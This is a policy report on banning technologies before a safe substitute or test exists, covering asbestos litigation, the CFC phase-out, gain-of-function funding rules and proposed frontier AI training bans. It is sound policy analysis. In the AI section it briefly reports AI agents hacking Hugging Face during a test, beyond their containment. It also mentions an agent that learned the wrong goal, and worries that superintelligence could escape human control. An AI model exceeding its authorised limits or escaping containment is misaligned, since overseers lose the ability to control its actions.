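# Banning a technology before a safe alternative can be specified: asbestos, CFCs, gain-of-function research and frontier AI training

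## What it means to ban something before a safe version is known

Regulators sometimes ban a product or practice when they can identify its harm but nobody can yet specify a safe way to do the same job. Governments have imposed such bans, or something close to them, on asbestos, CFCs (a family of refrigerants) and a class of laboratory experiments on viruses (gain-of-function research). Some researchers and public figures now want one for the most powerful AI systems. A firm under an ordinary safety rule can carry on if it meets the rule's conditions, but a firm under this kind of ban has to stop, and it may get no settled answer about when, or on what terms, anyone can start again.

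### The terms

Most safety rules are either design standards, which prescribe the equipment or method, or performance standards, which set a result and leave the method to whoever has to comply. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, borrows an example from a 1988 American court case: a rule that a car must have lights is a design standard, and a rule that the driver must be able to see in the dark is a performance standard. The court's point was that these two rules differ very little in practice, since drivers use lights to see in the dark. But if somebody invented a cheaper way of seeing at night, a carmaker could use it under the performance standard and would still have to fit lights under the design standard.

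A regulator has to know a method that works before writing a design standard, and what inspectors should check before writing a performance standard. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, summarised a Harvard workshop of officials and scholars and warned that reliable information about performance can be difficult or even impossible to get. In one of their examples, a regulator can require that plants beside a railway never become a fire hazard or block the view, or that they stay at least three feet from the track. The fire-hazard rule is much closer to what the regulator cares about, but inspectors need judgement to apply it, whereas they can check the three feet with a tape measure. The workshop also distinguished standards based on measurement, such as the emissions from a smokestack, from standards based on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear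 plant. Prediction is the weaker basis, but it may be the only one available for an accident that must not happen even once.

A ban forbids an activity outright, as when a town council prohibits swimming in the town lake. In slides on regulatory design, Coglianese classes commands to "take or avoid an action" as rules about means, and a ban is a command to avoid an action. Regulators need to know less to impose a ban than to set either kind of standard. The town council has to know that swimmers are falling ill, but not how to clean the water.

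A moratorium, or pause, is a ban meant to be temporary, whether or not anyone has defined its end. For example, a council might close a lake to swimmers "for now". The exit condition is what must be true, or what somebody must decide, before swimming resumes, such as three clean water samples in a row. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls the condition for any easing of the limits a "relaxation condition" and the condition for ending the agreement a "termination condition".

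The default rule settles what happens if nobody ever meets the exit condition or the parties cannot agree on it. If the council runs out of money and stops sampling the water, the default determines whether the sign stays up indefinitely or the order lapses at the end of the summer and people swim in a lake that no one has checked. This hardly matters if the samples will be back next week, but the default may decide more than the exit condition does if an answer is decades away. Treaty drafters have said little about it. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The clauses they do have deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

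### Three situations

Bans of this sort differ in how much people know when the ban begins. To compare these cases, this report uses its own three-part division, with labels that regulators and scholars do not use.

When a *substitute is known*, a different product or process already does the job and complies with the rule, but it costs more or lacks a track record. The dispute is then about the cost, how good the replacement has to be, and who has to show that it is good enough.

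Sometimes nobody has a safe substitute yet, but people know how to test for one. For example, a new refrigerant must not destroy ozone. A chemist can test whether a candidate fluid meets this requirement, and a legislature can write the requirement into law before any suitable fluid exists. The test need not cover every danger, and a refrigerant that passes may still be poisonous or flammable. But it gives inventors a target and sets a condition for lifting the ban.

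*The test is missing.* Nobody can write the requirement that a safe version would have to meet. An inventor may claim to have a safe version, but the regulator has no agreed way to check. In the lake example, swimmers fall ill and no doctor can identify the cause. A clean sample would not show that the water was safe, because the laboratory would not know what to look for. The council could still reopen the lake, but the condition for doing so would have to be something other than a measurement, such as a date, a vote, a committee's verdict or a policy that someone has yet to write.

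Asbestos provisionally falls under *substitute known*. Builders and manufacturers could use other fibres and insulating materials for many of the same purposes, and much of the argument was about the price, durability and safety of those replacements. CFCs, the chlorine-bearing chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, start under *test known* because chemists could state the ozone requirement for replacements before industry had one for every use. Governments still moved cautiously. Finke notes that the signatories of the 1985 Vienna Convention committed themselves to research but accepted no binding cut in emissions.

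Gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other biological agent new or stronger properties, is harder to classify. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or substantially risk any of seven outcomes, if they could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include easier transmission, resistance to treatment and a changed range of hosts. Officials have to apply these criteria to experiments that nobody has yet performed, and "significant" is a matter of judgement, so an independent body is to review the doubtful proposals one at a time.

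The funding pause that preceded this policy had an even looser exit condition. President Trump ordered the pause in May 2025, to last until officials could put in place what the White House called a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", as reported in Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). Officials could meet that condition by writing a document, without anyone learning anything new about viruses. Gain-of-function research therefore falls between *test known* and *test missing* for now.

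These placements may change as the detailed histories come in. A technology can also have two labels if one of its uses has a cheap replacement and another has none.

### Frontier AI training and the dispute over banning it

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for any input. Training sets the weights automatically, without engineers writing them. A computer runs the model on vast quantities of text, images and other data, and adjusts the weights after each error so that the next attempt is slightly better. Later stages reinforce outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Frontier AI training is the computation that produces models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached, and it can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developers choose the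 data and the rewards, but they cannot tell from the finished weights what the model has learned to pursue. In one small experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. A similar mistake would matter a great deal in a system that could write software, make long plans and act over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as occurring when a model goes beyond its authorised limits to the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results.

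Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the training has to stop. They fear that a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could escape human control and cause human extinction, and they hold that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align such a system with human values. They want the halt to come before training because a dangerous model, once it exists, can do harm merely by running. Others oppose a ban. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). In December, Gao Wen, who advises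 the Chinese government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). A ban would also delay whatever good the next models might do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and open some paths to authoritarian abuse, but they think the race is worse.

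Johnson's objection is about what rivals would do, not whether training is safe, so a ban that also bound rivals would answer much of it. Scher and colleagues accept the objection for a country acting alone, estimating that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) addresses the same worry through the exit condition, describing a pause in which a single company resumes training if the others do not follow. This condition is easier to write than most because applying it doesn't require knowing what safe training looks like, though ambiguous evidence about rivals' intentions could still make it hard to judge whether the condition has been met.

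Gao wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without hindering progress, but there is no test for whether a system is trustworthy. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants much stricter rules, but of a similar form. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) calls for licences that would force companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. Both are asking for a performance standard, and somebody would have to check whether a given system met it.

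There is no agreed way to check whether frontier AI training is safe. Finke treats progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI, as a possible ground for relaxing limits, but calls how to determine that progress "an open problem". Testing can also go wrong. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. This is good evidence that developers can fail to contain a system while testing it, but much weaker evidence that they could permanently lose control of one. Frontier AI training provisionally belongs under *test missing*, and it would move to *test known* if researchers agreed on a measurement they trusted.

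### A ban that waits for a consensus

The best-known proposal for an AI ban would end with an agreement rather than a test, as one would expect when no test exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short open letter released on 22 October 2025, has drawn more than 70,000 signatures. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in". It specifies no measurement or date, and the ban continues by default until scientists reach an agreement whose content nobody can yet supply. The statement also doesn't mention training. Scher and colleagues drafted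 their treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice, with limits on the computation used in a training run.

Supporters of the Statement disagree on what to call it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the word "moratorium", which fits the definition above. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell is describing a performance standard, but no one can yet say which measures are adequate. Until someone can, a developer can comply only by not building the technology, so the requirement has the same effect as a ban. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who also signed, said on the same occasion that researchers still have to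 work out how to design AI systems that are incapable of harming people.

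## Asbestos and who must show that a substitute exists

Asbestos is a family of natural mineral fibres that resist fire and most chemicals. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers put it into insulation, cement, roofing, pipes and brake linings. Workers who breathed the dust developed lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen), often decades later. By the 1980s other materials could replace it in many of these products, though not all. The United States issued a ban in 1989, lost most of it in court in 1991 and did not issue another until 2024. France banned asbestos from 1997, and the European Union followed in 1999. Much of the difference between the American and European outcomes came from who had to prove what about the alternatives.

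Before a ban can stand, somebody may have to show that milder rules would not be enough, that a substitute exists, and that the substitute is less harmful than what it replaces. The evidence is usually incomplete, so much depends on who has the burden of proof and therefore loses when evidence is missing. Suppose a factory seals its pipes with asbestos, and nobody has tested the new asbestos-free seal at that factory's temperatures. If the regulator has to prove that the new seal works, the factory keeps its asbestos until someone runs the trial, and it has little reason to run one itself. If the factory has to prove that the new seal fails, the ban applies in the meantime, so the factory has a strong reason to test the seal quickly.

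### The staged ban of 1989

In July 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the manufacture, import, processing and sale of almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which lets it restrict or ban dangerous chemicals. According to *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit ruling that ended most of the ban, the agency had begun work in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure. EPA divided the ban into three stages and assigned each product to one based on how toxic the product was and how soon the agency expected adequate substitutes.

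The first stage, in August 1990, covered products such as roofing felt, floor tiles and protective clothing. The second, on 25 August 1993, covered most brakes for new vehicles. The third, on 26 August 1996, covered products including replacement brakes and cement pipe. After each date, companies had one more year to sell their stock. EPA exempted a few uses, including rocket engines and battery separators, because it saw no sign of a cost-effective substitute. For some other products without a substitute, it set a date anyway and expected industry to invent a substitute by then.

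EPA estimated that the rule would cost $450–800 million, depending on the price of the substitutes. It would save 202 lives, or 148 if the agency discounted future lives in the way that economists discount future money. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, but the average concealed wide differences. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths avoided, at a comparatively low cost. Several other bans cost far more for each life:

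| Product | Estimated cost | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

The table understates the lives saved because EPA stopped counting at 2000. A twenty-year-old who started work when the court ruled would still be at risk more than thirty years later. EPA called the lives saved after 2000 "unquantified benefits" and relied on them to defend the most expensive bans.

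### The duty to try milder rules first

Manufacturers, a Canadian mining company and others challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The judges accepted that asbestos is dangerous and that EPA could regulate it across many industries at once, but they objected to how the agency had chosen the remedy.

The 1976 Act required EPA to protect people from an unreasonable risk "using the least burdensome requirements", and it listed the possible requirements from a total ban down to measures such as labelling. The Fifth Circuit held that EPA had to consider these in order, starting with the least burdensome, and work out the costs and benefits of each. EPA could impose a ban only after showing that no less burdensome measure would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A ban came last because even a very strict standard leaves a manufacturer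 the chance to invest and meet it.

EPA had compared the existing rules only with a complete ban, in five versions that differed only in their dates. It had rejected warning labels and tighter workplace controls without calculating how many lives they would save, because it believed no level of exposure was free of risk. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. It also objected that EPA refused to compare the ban with a workplace that already used the best available controls. Ventilation and masks might save some of the lives that EPA had credited to the ban, at lower cost.

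The judges had a point about the missing numbers, because without them nobody could tell whether a milder rule would have worked. But they wanted an enormous amount of analysis. EPA had already spent ten years on the rule, and it would now have to repeat its calculations for each product at each level of restriction. In practice, anything it could not calculate counted against the ban. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits can decide a close case, but they did not let EPA stop counting benefits after thirteen years and then use the lives saved after that to justify almost any cost.

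### Products with no substitute

The Fifth Circuit was most troubled by EPA's bans on products that had no substitute yet. EPA argued that a ban would itself lead companies to invent one. If they failed, the agency could grant a waiver that temporarily extended the deadline, letting companies continue to use asbestos.

The judges agreed that a ban can lead to great innovation and that an agency may set standards that require new technology. But they did not accept that the waiver made the ban harmless. A company that wanted a waiver would have to convince EPA that it deserved one, and EPA had said it would grant them only in "very limited circumstances". The waiver therefore moved the burden of proof from the agency to the company. The court held that EPA needed "a stronger case" to justify a ban where no substitute existed.

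This part of the ruling is most relevant to frontier AI training, which has no known safe substitute. Under a law like the 1976 Act, a regulator would have to make that stronger case and also show that audits, security rules and every other lesser measure would fail. Aguirre's licensing proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer instead, and refuse a licence to any who could not meet it.

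### Brakes, pipes and the dangers of substitutes

EPA had declined to weigh the harm that substitutes might do, even when they were already known to cause cancer. It argued that the risks of asbestos were serious and well recognised, and that the agency should not wait until someone had fully measured the risks of every replacement. This worry is reasonable, because a manufacturer can always ask for one more study. But the Fifth Circuit answered that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or its replacement causes it, and that EPA could not claim to know its rule would make anyone safer without weighing the harm from substitutes.

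The judges thought the ban on asbestos brakes was the best-supported part of the rule, and said that EPA's figures on exposure and cost might have persuaded them. But they could not overlook the possibility that worse brakes would kill people on the road. Nearly all new vehicles already came with asbestos-free disc brakes and were designed to work without asbestos. Older vehicles had brake systems designed around asbestos, which insulates better than its substitutes, and their owners would need replacement linings until the vehicles wore out.

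EPA had itself commissioned a study of the question from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which concluded that many of the proposed substitutes were not available and would not be soon, especially for replacement brakes, and that they might or might not be safe. EPA responded that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would soon regulate asbestos-free brakes. This did not satisfy the court, because a regulation would not help if nobody knew how to make a good asbestos-free lining for an old car. None of this evidence showed that the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented, but EPA had the burden of proof and did not know whether it would.

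The court's argument about pipe was similar but less convincing. The likely replacements were ductile iron and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might carry the same individual cancer risk as making asbestos pipe. The judges compared an estimate of up to twenty deaths a year from PVC plants with the three lives that the pipe ban would save in thirteen years. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the estimate covered PVC plants in general, and the ban would have added only the deaths from making extra pipe. But EPA had not estimated those deaths either.

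The judges required EPA to compare risks only once an interested party produced credible evidence that a substitute was toxic or worked less well than asbestos. EPA did not have to seek out and test every substitute. This limit is sensible, but it gives a manufacturer of asbestos products good reason to look only for evidence against substitutes.

The remaining ban covered only flooring felt, rollboard, three kinds of paper and any new use of asbestos in products that had not historically contained it (EPA, *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*). Rothschild (2024, *Harvard Environmental Law Review*) writes that the Act was long considered a dead letter after the ruling. EPA did not try again to ban the use of a chemical under the original version of the law. American companies still gave up most asbestos because lawsuits and workplace limits made it expensive to use. Consumption fell from about 800,000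 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. It might have fallen faster under the ban, but how much faster is unknown.

### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress amended the Act in 2016 and removed the words "least burdensome". EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must regulate "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. The federal appeals court in New York quoted both provisions in *Labor Council v. EPA*, an earlier case about a solvent. EPA still considers costs when it chooses between measures, and it must publish the costs and benefits of its rule and at least one alternative, but it no longer has to rule out every less burdensome measure before choosing a stricter one.

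The amended Act also requires EPA to consider substitutes before it bans a use and when it sets the transition period. EPA must consider, "to the extent practicable", whether "technically and economically feasible alternatives that benefit health or the environment" will be reasonably available when the ban takes effect. It can therefore count a product that is still in development when it writes the rule, but an alternative must be better for health or the environment than the use it replaces. Because EPA only has to consider alternatives, the lack of one does not by itself defeat a ban. Congress thus kept the 1991 court's concern about dangerous substitutes but made it much easier to satisfy. A separate provision allows exemptions for critical uses that have no safer alternative.

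In 1991 the lack of a substitute was mainly an argument against having a ban at all, but since 2016 it has mainly been an argument about when a ban should take effect.

### The 2024 rule, use by use

In March 2024 the EPA banned the known remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. Chrysotile is the only raw asbestos the United States is known to import, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

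Chlorine plants got some of the longest deadlines. They pass an electric current through salt water, which produces chlorine at one electrode and hydrogen and caustic soda at the other. A barrier has to separate the two sides because chlorine and hydrogen can explode when they mix, and eight American plants still used a porous asbestos diaphragm. Substitutes already existed, since other plants used asbestos-free diaphragms or plastic membranes. But a company that converts an old plant to membranes has to replace the cells and much of the equipment around them, get permits and wait for one of the few suppliers. EPA also wanted to avoid a shortage of chlorine, which water companies use to disinfect drinking water.

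EPA proposed a two-year deadline in 2022, but in the final rule it gave the plants until 28 May 2029 to stop using asbestos diaphragms. It banned imports of asbestos for diaphragms from 28 May 2024. A company that is converting several plants to membranes has until 2032 for the second and 2036 for the third. In the meantime, the plants must protect their workers, and since 25 November 2024 they have had to keep airborne asbestos below an interim limit. EPA adopted the rule while acknowledging that the substitutes contain more PFAS, a family of persistent fluorinated chemicals, than asbestos diaphragms do.

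EPA gave most chemical manufacturers until May 2026 to stop installing asbestos sheet gaskets, which are flat seals between sections of pipe, and let them leave gaskets already in place until they wore out. Producers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, have until May 2029 because their process sends hot, corrosive gas through the pipes and they needed time to find and test seals that could withstand it. Plants that process nuclear material also have until 2029. The Savannah River Site, a federal nuclear complex in South Carolina, has until the end of 2037 so that its disposal of nuclear material can stay on schedule.

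EPA set the shortest deadline, November 2024, for oilfield brake blocks, replacement car brakes and various other gaskets, because substitutes were already on sale. Replacement brakes were by 2024 one of EPA's easiest cases, although they had been one of its most difficult in 1991.

The label *substitute known* therefore fits asbestos brakes today but did not fit replacement brakes in 1991. It also fits chlorine plants, where the difficulty was time and money. Gaskets for titanium dioxide production were closer to *test known*, because engineers did not yet have a proven replacement but could state the heat and corrosion it would have to withstand. A single ban date for all uses of asbestos would have been too late for the brakes or too early for the gaskets.

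### How the ban survived without a ruling on its merits

Both sides sued over the rule. Chemical industry associations objected to the parts that affected chlorine and chemical plants. The American Chemistry Council's *2026 ACC Withdrawal of Issues* (2026) restates their complaint that EPA went beyond "the extent necessary" and considered no real alternative to a ban. That argument is close to the one that won in 1991. The United Steelworkers complained that EPA gave interim protection to gasket workers at titanium dioxide plants but not at other chemical plants. Public health groups wanted EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos.

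In June 2025, under a new administration, EPA told the court that it planned to reconsider the rule, including whether permanent workplace protections could replace parts of the ban. It expected this to take about thirty months. The workers' compensation lawyer Gelman (2026) recounts in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the agency abandoned the plan in July and went back to defending the rule.

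Meanwhile, the deadlines continued to take effect. In May 2026 the industry coalition dropped one of its claims because, as Bloomberg Law reported, the companies were already complying with the requirement and a victory would no longer help them. Olin, a chlorine producer that had sued in its own name, withdrew the same month. At the oral argument in June, the judges asked almost entirely about standing, the right to bring the case, according to E&E News' *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. They showed little interest in whether EPA had done too much or too little.

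On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) for lack of standing. To have standing, a challenger must show that the rule injures it or its members, and that a court could remedy the injury. The industry associations had addressed standing in little more than a sentence, and Gelman notes that the record did not show which companies belonged to which association when they sued. "We don't fill in the blanks for petitioners", the judges wrote. The Steelworkers described thousands of exposed gasket workers but did not name any of them. A firefighters' union cited figures showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the usual rate, but the court considered its claim of future harm too vague.

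The same court that struck down the earlier ban therefore left this one in place, but the judges did not decide whether EPA had properly considered milder rules or substitutes. In a footnote, they acknowledged that another panel of the court had recently "vacated a similar EPA rule on the merits", but declined to discuss how that might affect future challenges.

### What went wrong with the methylene chloride rule

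That other case, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, was decided on 15 September 2026 and concerned methylene chloride, a solvent in some paint strippers and industrial processes. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that in 2024 EPA banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. One control limited average exposure over eight hours to 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the existing workplace standard. The court vacated (cancelled) the rule and sent the matter back to EPA.

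According to Jones, the court had three main objections. First, EPA had made a single finding that the chemical as a whole posed an unreasonable risk, when the Act required a finding for each use. This was a problem for EPA because its own 2020 evaluation had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 uses and none in the other six, as Bergeson (2026) points out in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*. Second, the agency had assumed, without substantial evidence, that workers wear no protective equipment. Third, it had not shown that its bans and limits went no further than necessary. EPA had already weakened its defence in May 2025, when it told the court that it would no longer support two of its earlier positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

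Substitute solvents do not seem to have decided the case. They are not among the grounds Jones describes, and the key takeaways in Bergeson's *The East Fork Decision* (2026) all concern the quality of EPA's evidence. Business groups had complained in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief East Fork Enterprises Inc. v. EPA* that the agency did not consider meaningful alternatives, but they meant other ways of regulating. The court's reasoning was close to theirs on that narrower point. If respirators and gloves already remove the risk from some use of the solvent, a ban on that use goes further than necessary. Congress deleted "least burdensome", but a similar test may have returned through the words that replaced it. A chemical company with proper evidence of standing might have tried the same argument against the asbestos ban.

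### Controlled use in France and the European Union

Canada made a version of this argument against France, where a decree of December 1996 banned asbestos from the following month and allowed only temporary exceptions. A product could qualify if no available substitute was both less dangerous to workers, on current scientific knowledge, and technically safe for its purpose. The company had to declare that its product qualified and supply the evidence, and the government reviewed the list of exceptions every year. So in France the company had to show that there was no such substitute, whereas in the United States the EPA had to justify a ban even where none existed.

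Canada, a major exporter of chrysotile, challenged the French decree at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under trade law, a country may restrict a product if this is "necessary" to protect health. A restriction is not necessary if a milder measure would protect health as well and is reasonably available. Canada proposed "controlled use", in which workers would continue to handle asbestos under strict safety procedures. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected the argument in March 2001. It held that each country may choose its own level of protection, and that France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. Controlled use would leave a significant risk even when people followed the procedures, and it was especially doubtful that it could work for builders and people repairing their own homes. France did not have to accept a measure that "would involve a continuation of the very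 risk" it wanted to stop.

The American judges in 1991 and the Appellate Body in 2001 considered much the same milder alternative to a ban, but they reached different conclusions, mainly because the goals were different. EPA had to identify an acceptable level of risk and then find the least burdensome way of reaching it, and workplace controls would quite possibly have been enough. France was free to aim for no risk at all, which careful handling cannot achieve.

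Canada also objected that the replacement fibres might be dangerous. The Appellate Body agreed that the evidence did not show they were harmless, but found it sufficient that the evidence showed they were less dangerous than chrysotile. In 1989 EPA had also believed that its substitutes were less dangerous than asbestos, but it had refused to make the comparison.

The European Union's directive of July 1999 gave member states until 1 January 2005 to ban chrysotile. The one exception let governments allow asbestos diaphragms in existing chlorine plants until the diaphragms reached the end of their service life or suitable asbestos-free substitutes became available, whichever came first. Someone had to judge whether a substitute was suitable, and the plant owners, who knew the most about this, had the least reason to say that one was. The exception had no final date until 2016, when the EU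 set one of 1 July 2025. The United States set final dates for its chlorine plants at the outset, and those dates apply whether or not anyone agrees that the replacement membranes are good enough.

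## CFCs and a phase-out that was revised as substitutes appeared

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they evaporate at low temperatures. Chemists developed them in 1928 to replace the toxic and flammable fluids in early refrigerators, and companies later used them to propel deodorant out of spray cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards. The molecules are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a small amount can destroy a great deal of ozone.

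In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs even though several of the main uses had no working replacement. They also agreed on a way to change the limits as engineers and scientists learned more. Within five years they had used this process twice, first to require a complete phase-out and then to bring the final date forward.

### Thirteen years of argument about feasibility

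The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. At the time, aerosol sprays accounted for more than half of American use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. Sprays were the easiest products to change because most could use a pump or a different propellant instead. The United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols in 1978. According to the General Accounting Office's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), the ban, together with public concern and economic conditions, quickly cut production of CFCs for aerosols by 95 per cent.

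The remaining uses were harder. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson describes two attempts to find out how much harder. In 1979 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put the largest feasible cut in American CFC use at 25 per cent, whatever the price. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put it at 50 per cent. Both studies relied on surveys and interviews with industry, and the Academy's committee included a few industry experts. People who wanted deeper cuts couldn't show that these figures were wrong, because the engineers who might have known worked for the companies that made or used CFCs.

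EPA proposed a freeze on total CFC production in 1980 but did not pursue it. Manufacturers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and with no regulation in sight, nobody would have bought them. The lack of substitutes was an argument against a limit that would have given manufacturers a reason to develop them.

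Diplomats made more progress by leaving the question of limits aside. The treaty they adopted on 22 March 1985, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), has a separate article committing its members to research and systematic observation. It also set up a procedure for adding protocols, and an attached resolution called for one on CFCs. Part of the process for negotiating limits was therefore in place when British scientists reported later that year that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning every spring. An agreement on AI could follow the same order, with research first and limits later.

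### What companies could replace in 1987

The American ban had already shown that substitutes worked in most aerosols, the main exceptions being medical products such as inhalers. Companies elsewhere had little reason to adopt them. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, found that sprays still accounted for just over half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 used in the European Community in 1987.

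For refrigeration and air conditioning, chemists knew of two families of molecules that could behave like CFCs in a compressor but had less chlorine or none. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain some chlorine but also hydrogen, which makes most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. HFC-134a, the leading candidate to replace CFC-12, had passed the early tests for short-term toxicity, but the long-term tests would take another five to seven years, and nobody was making it in commercial quantities. Millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners were also designed for CFC-12.

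*Foams* differed in how easily they could be made without CFCs. Makers of disposable cups and food trays could switch to HCFC-22, which was already on sale and had about 5 per cent of the ozone-depleting power of CFC-11. Many of them pledged to give up CFCs by the end of 1988. Insulating foam was more difficult because the alternatives on the market let more heat through. Makers of soft foam for cushions could use more methylene chloride, but EPA already suspected that this solvent caused cancer. The Fifth Circuit struck down a later ban on it in 2026.

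Electronics companies used CFC-113 as a solvent to clean circuit boards. EPA listed more than a dozen other solvents as technically feasible substitutes, including benzene, methylene chloride and carbon tetrachloride, which damages the liver and kidneys and also depletes ozone. EPA staff explained that they had drawn up the list to estimate costs, not to recommend the chemicals. For fire extinguishers, which used related bromine compounds called halons, nobody had identified a chemical substitute with the same properties.

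The label *test known* therefore fits refrigeration but not every use of CFCs. A laboratory could measure a refrigerant's ozone depletion and toxicity, although the toxicity tests would take years. Aerosols fit the label *substitute known*. Solvents were somewhere in between, because a factory could find a replacement that cleaned well but not always one that was safe to breathe.

### The limits and how countries could meet them

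The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (United Nations Environment Programme, 1987) limited five CFCs in three steps. From July 1989 each country had to keep its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, at or below its 1986 level. The limit fell to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Similar limits applied to production. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, starting in 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay each step by ten years, and members had to stop importing them from countries outside the treaty.

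The limits applied to a weighted total rather than to each chemical. Each chemical's weight is its ozone-depleting potential, which is the amount of ozone it destroys relative to the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 has a potential of 1.0 by definition, and CFC-113 has a potential of 0.8.

Suppose a country used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986, mostly in spray cans, and 10,000 tonnes of CFC-113, mostly for cleaning circuit boards. Its baseline is

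(10,000 × 1.0) + (10,000 × 0.8) = 18,000 weighted tonnes,

so the final step leaves it 9,000. It can halve both chemicals, which gives 5,000 + 4,000 = 9,000. Or it can leave its electronics factories alone. Their CFC-113 uses up 8,000 of the 9,000 weighted tonnes, and the country has to cut CFC-11 from 10,000 tonnes to 1,000 by getting rid of almost all its CFC spray cans. If its factories find another solvent first, it can give up CFC-113 completely and keep 9,000 tonnes of CFC-11.

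A government could thus begin with the uses that had replacements and wait on the others, without having to know in 1987 which those would be. This flexibility also made the same percentage cut much easier for some countries than for others. McDonald calculated that the European Community could come close to the required halving just by ending its aerosol uses, but the United States had already cut its aerosol uses in 1978, before the baseline year. American companies would therefore have to find replacements for refrigerants, foams and solvents much sooner.

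### Provisions for changing the limits

The halving was to take effect automatically unless the parties voted to stop it. Stopping it required two-thirds of those voting, and they had to represent at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption. Countries that together used just over a third of the chemicals could therefore keep the halving in place. This is a default rule in the sense used earlier, because the stricter limit applied if the parties could not agree whether industry was ready.

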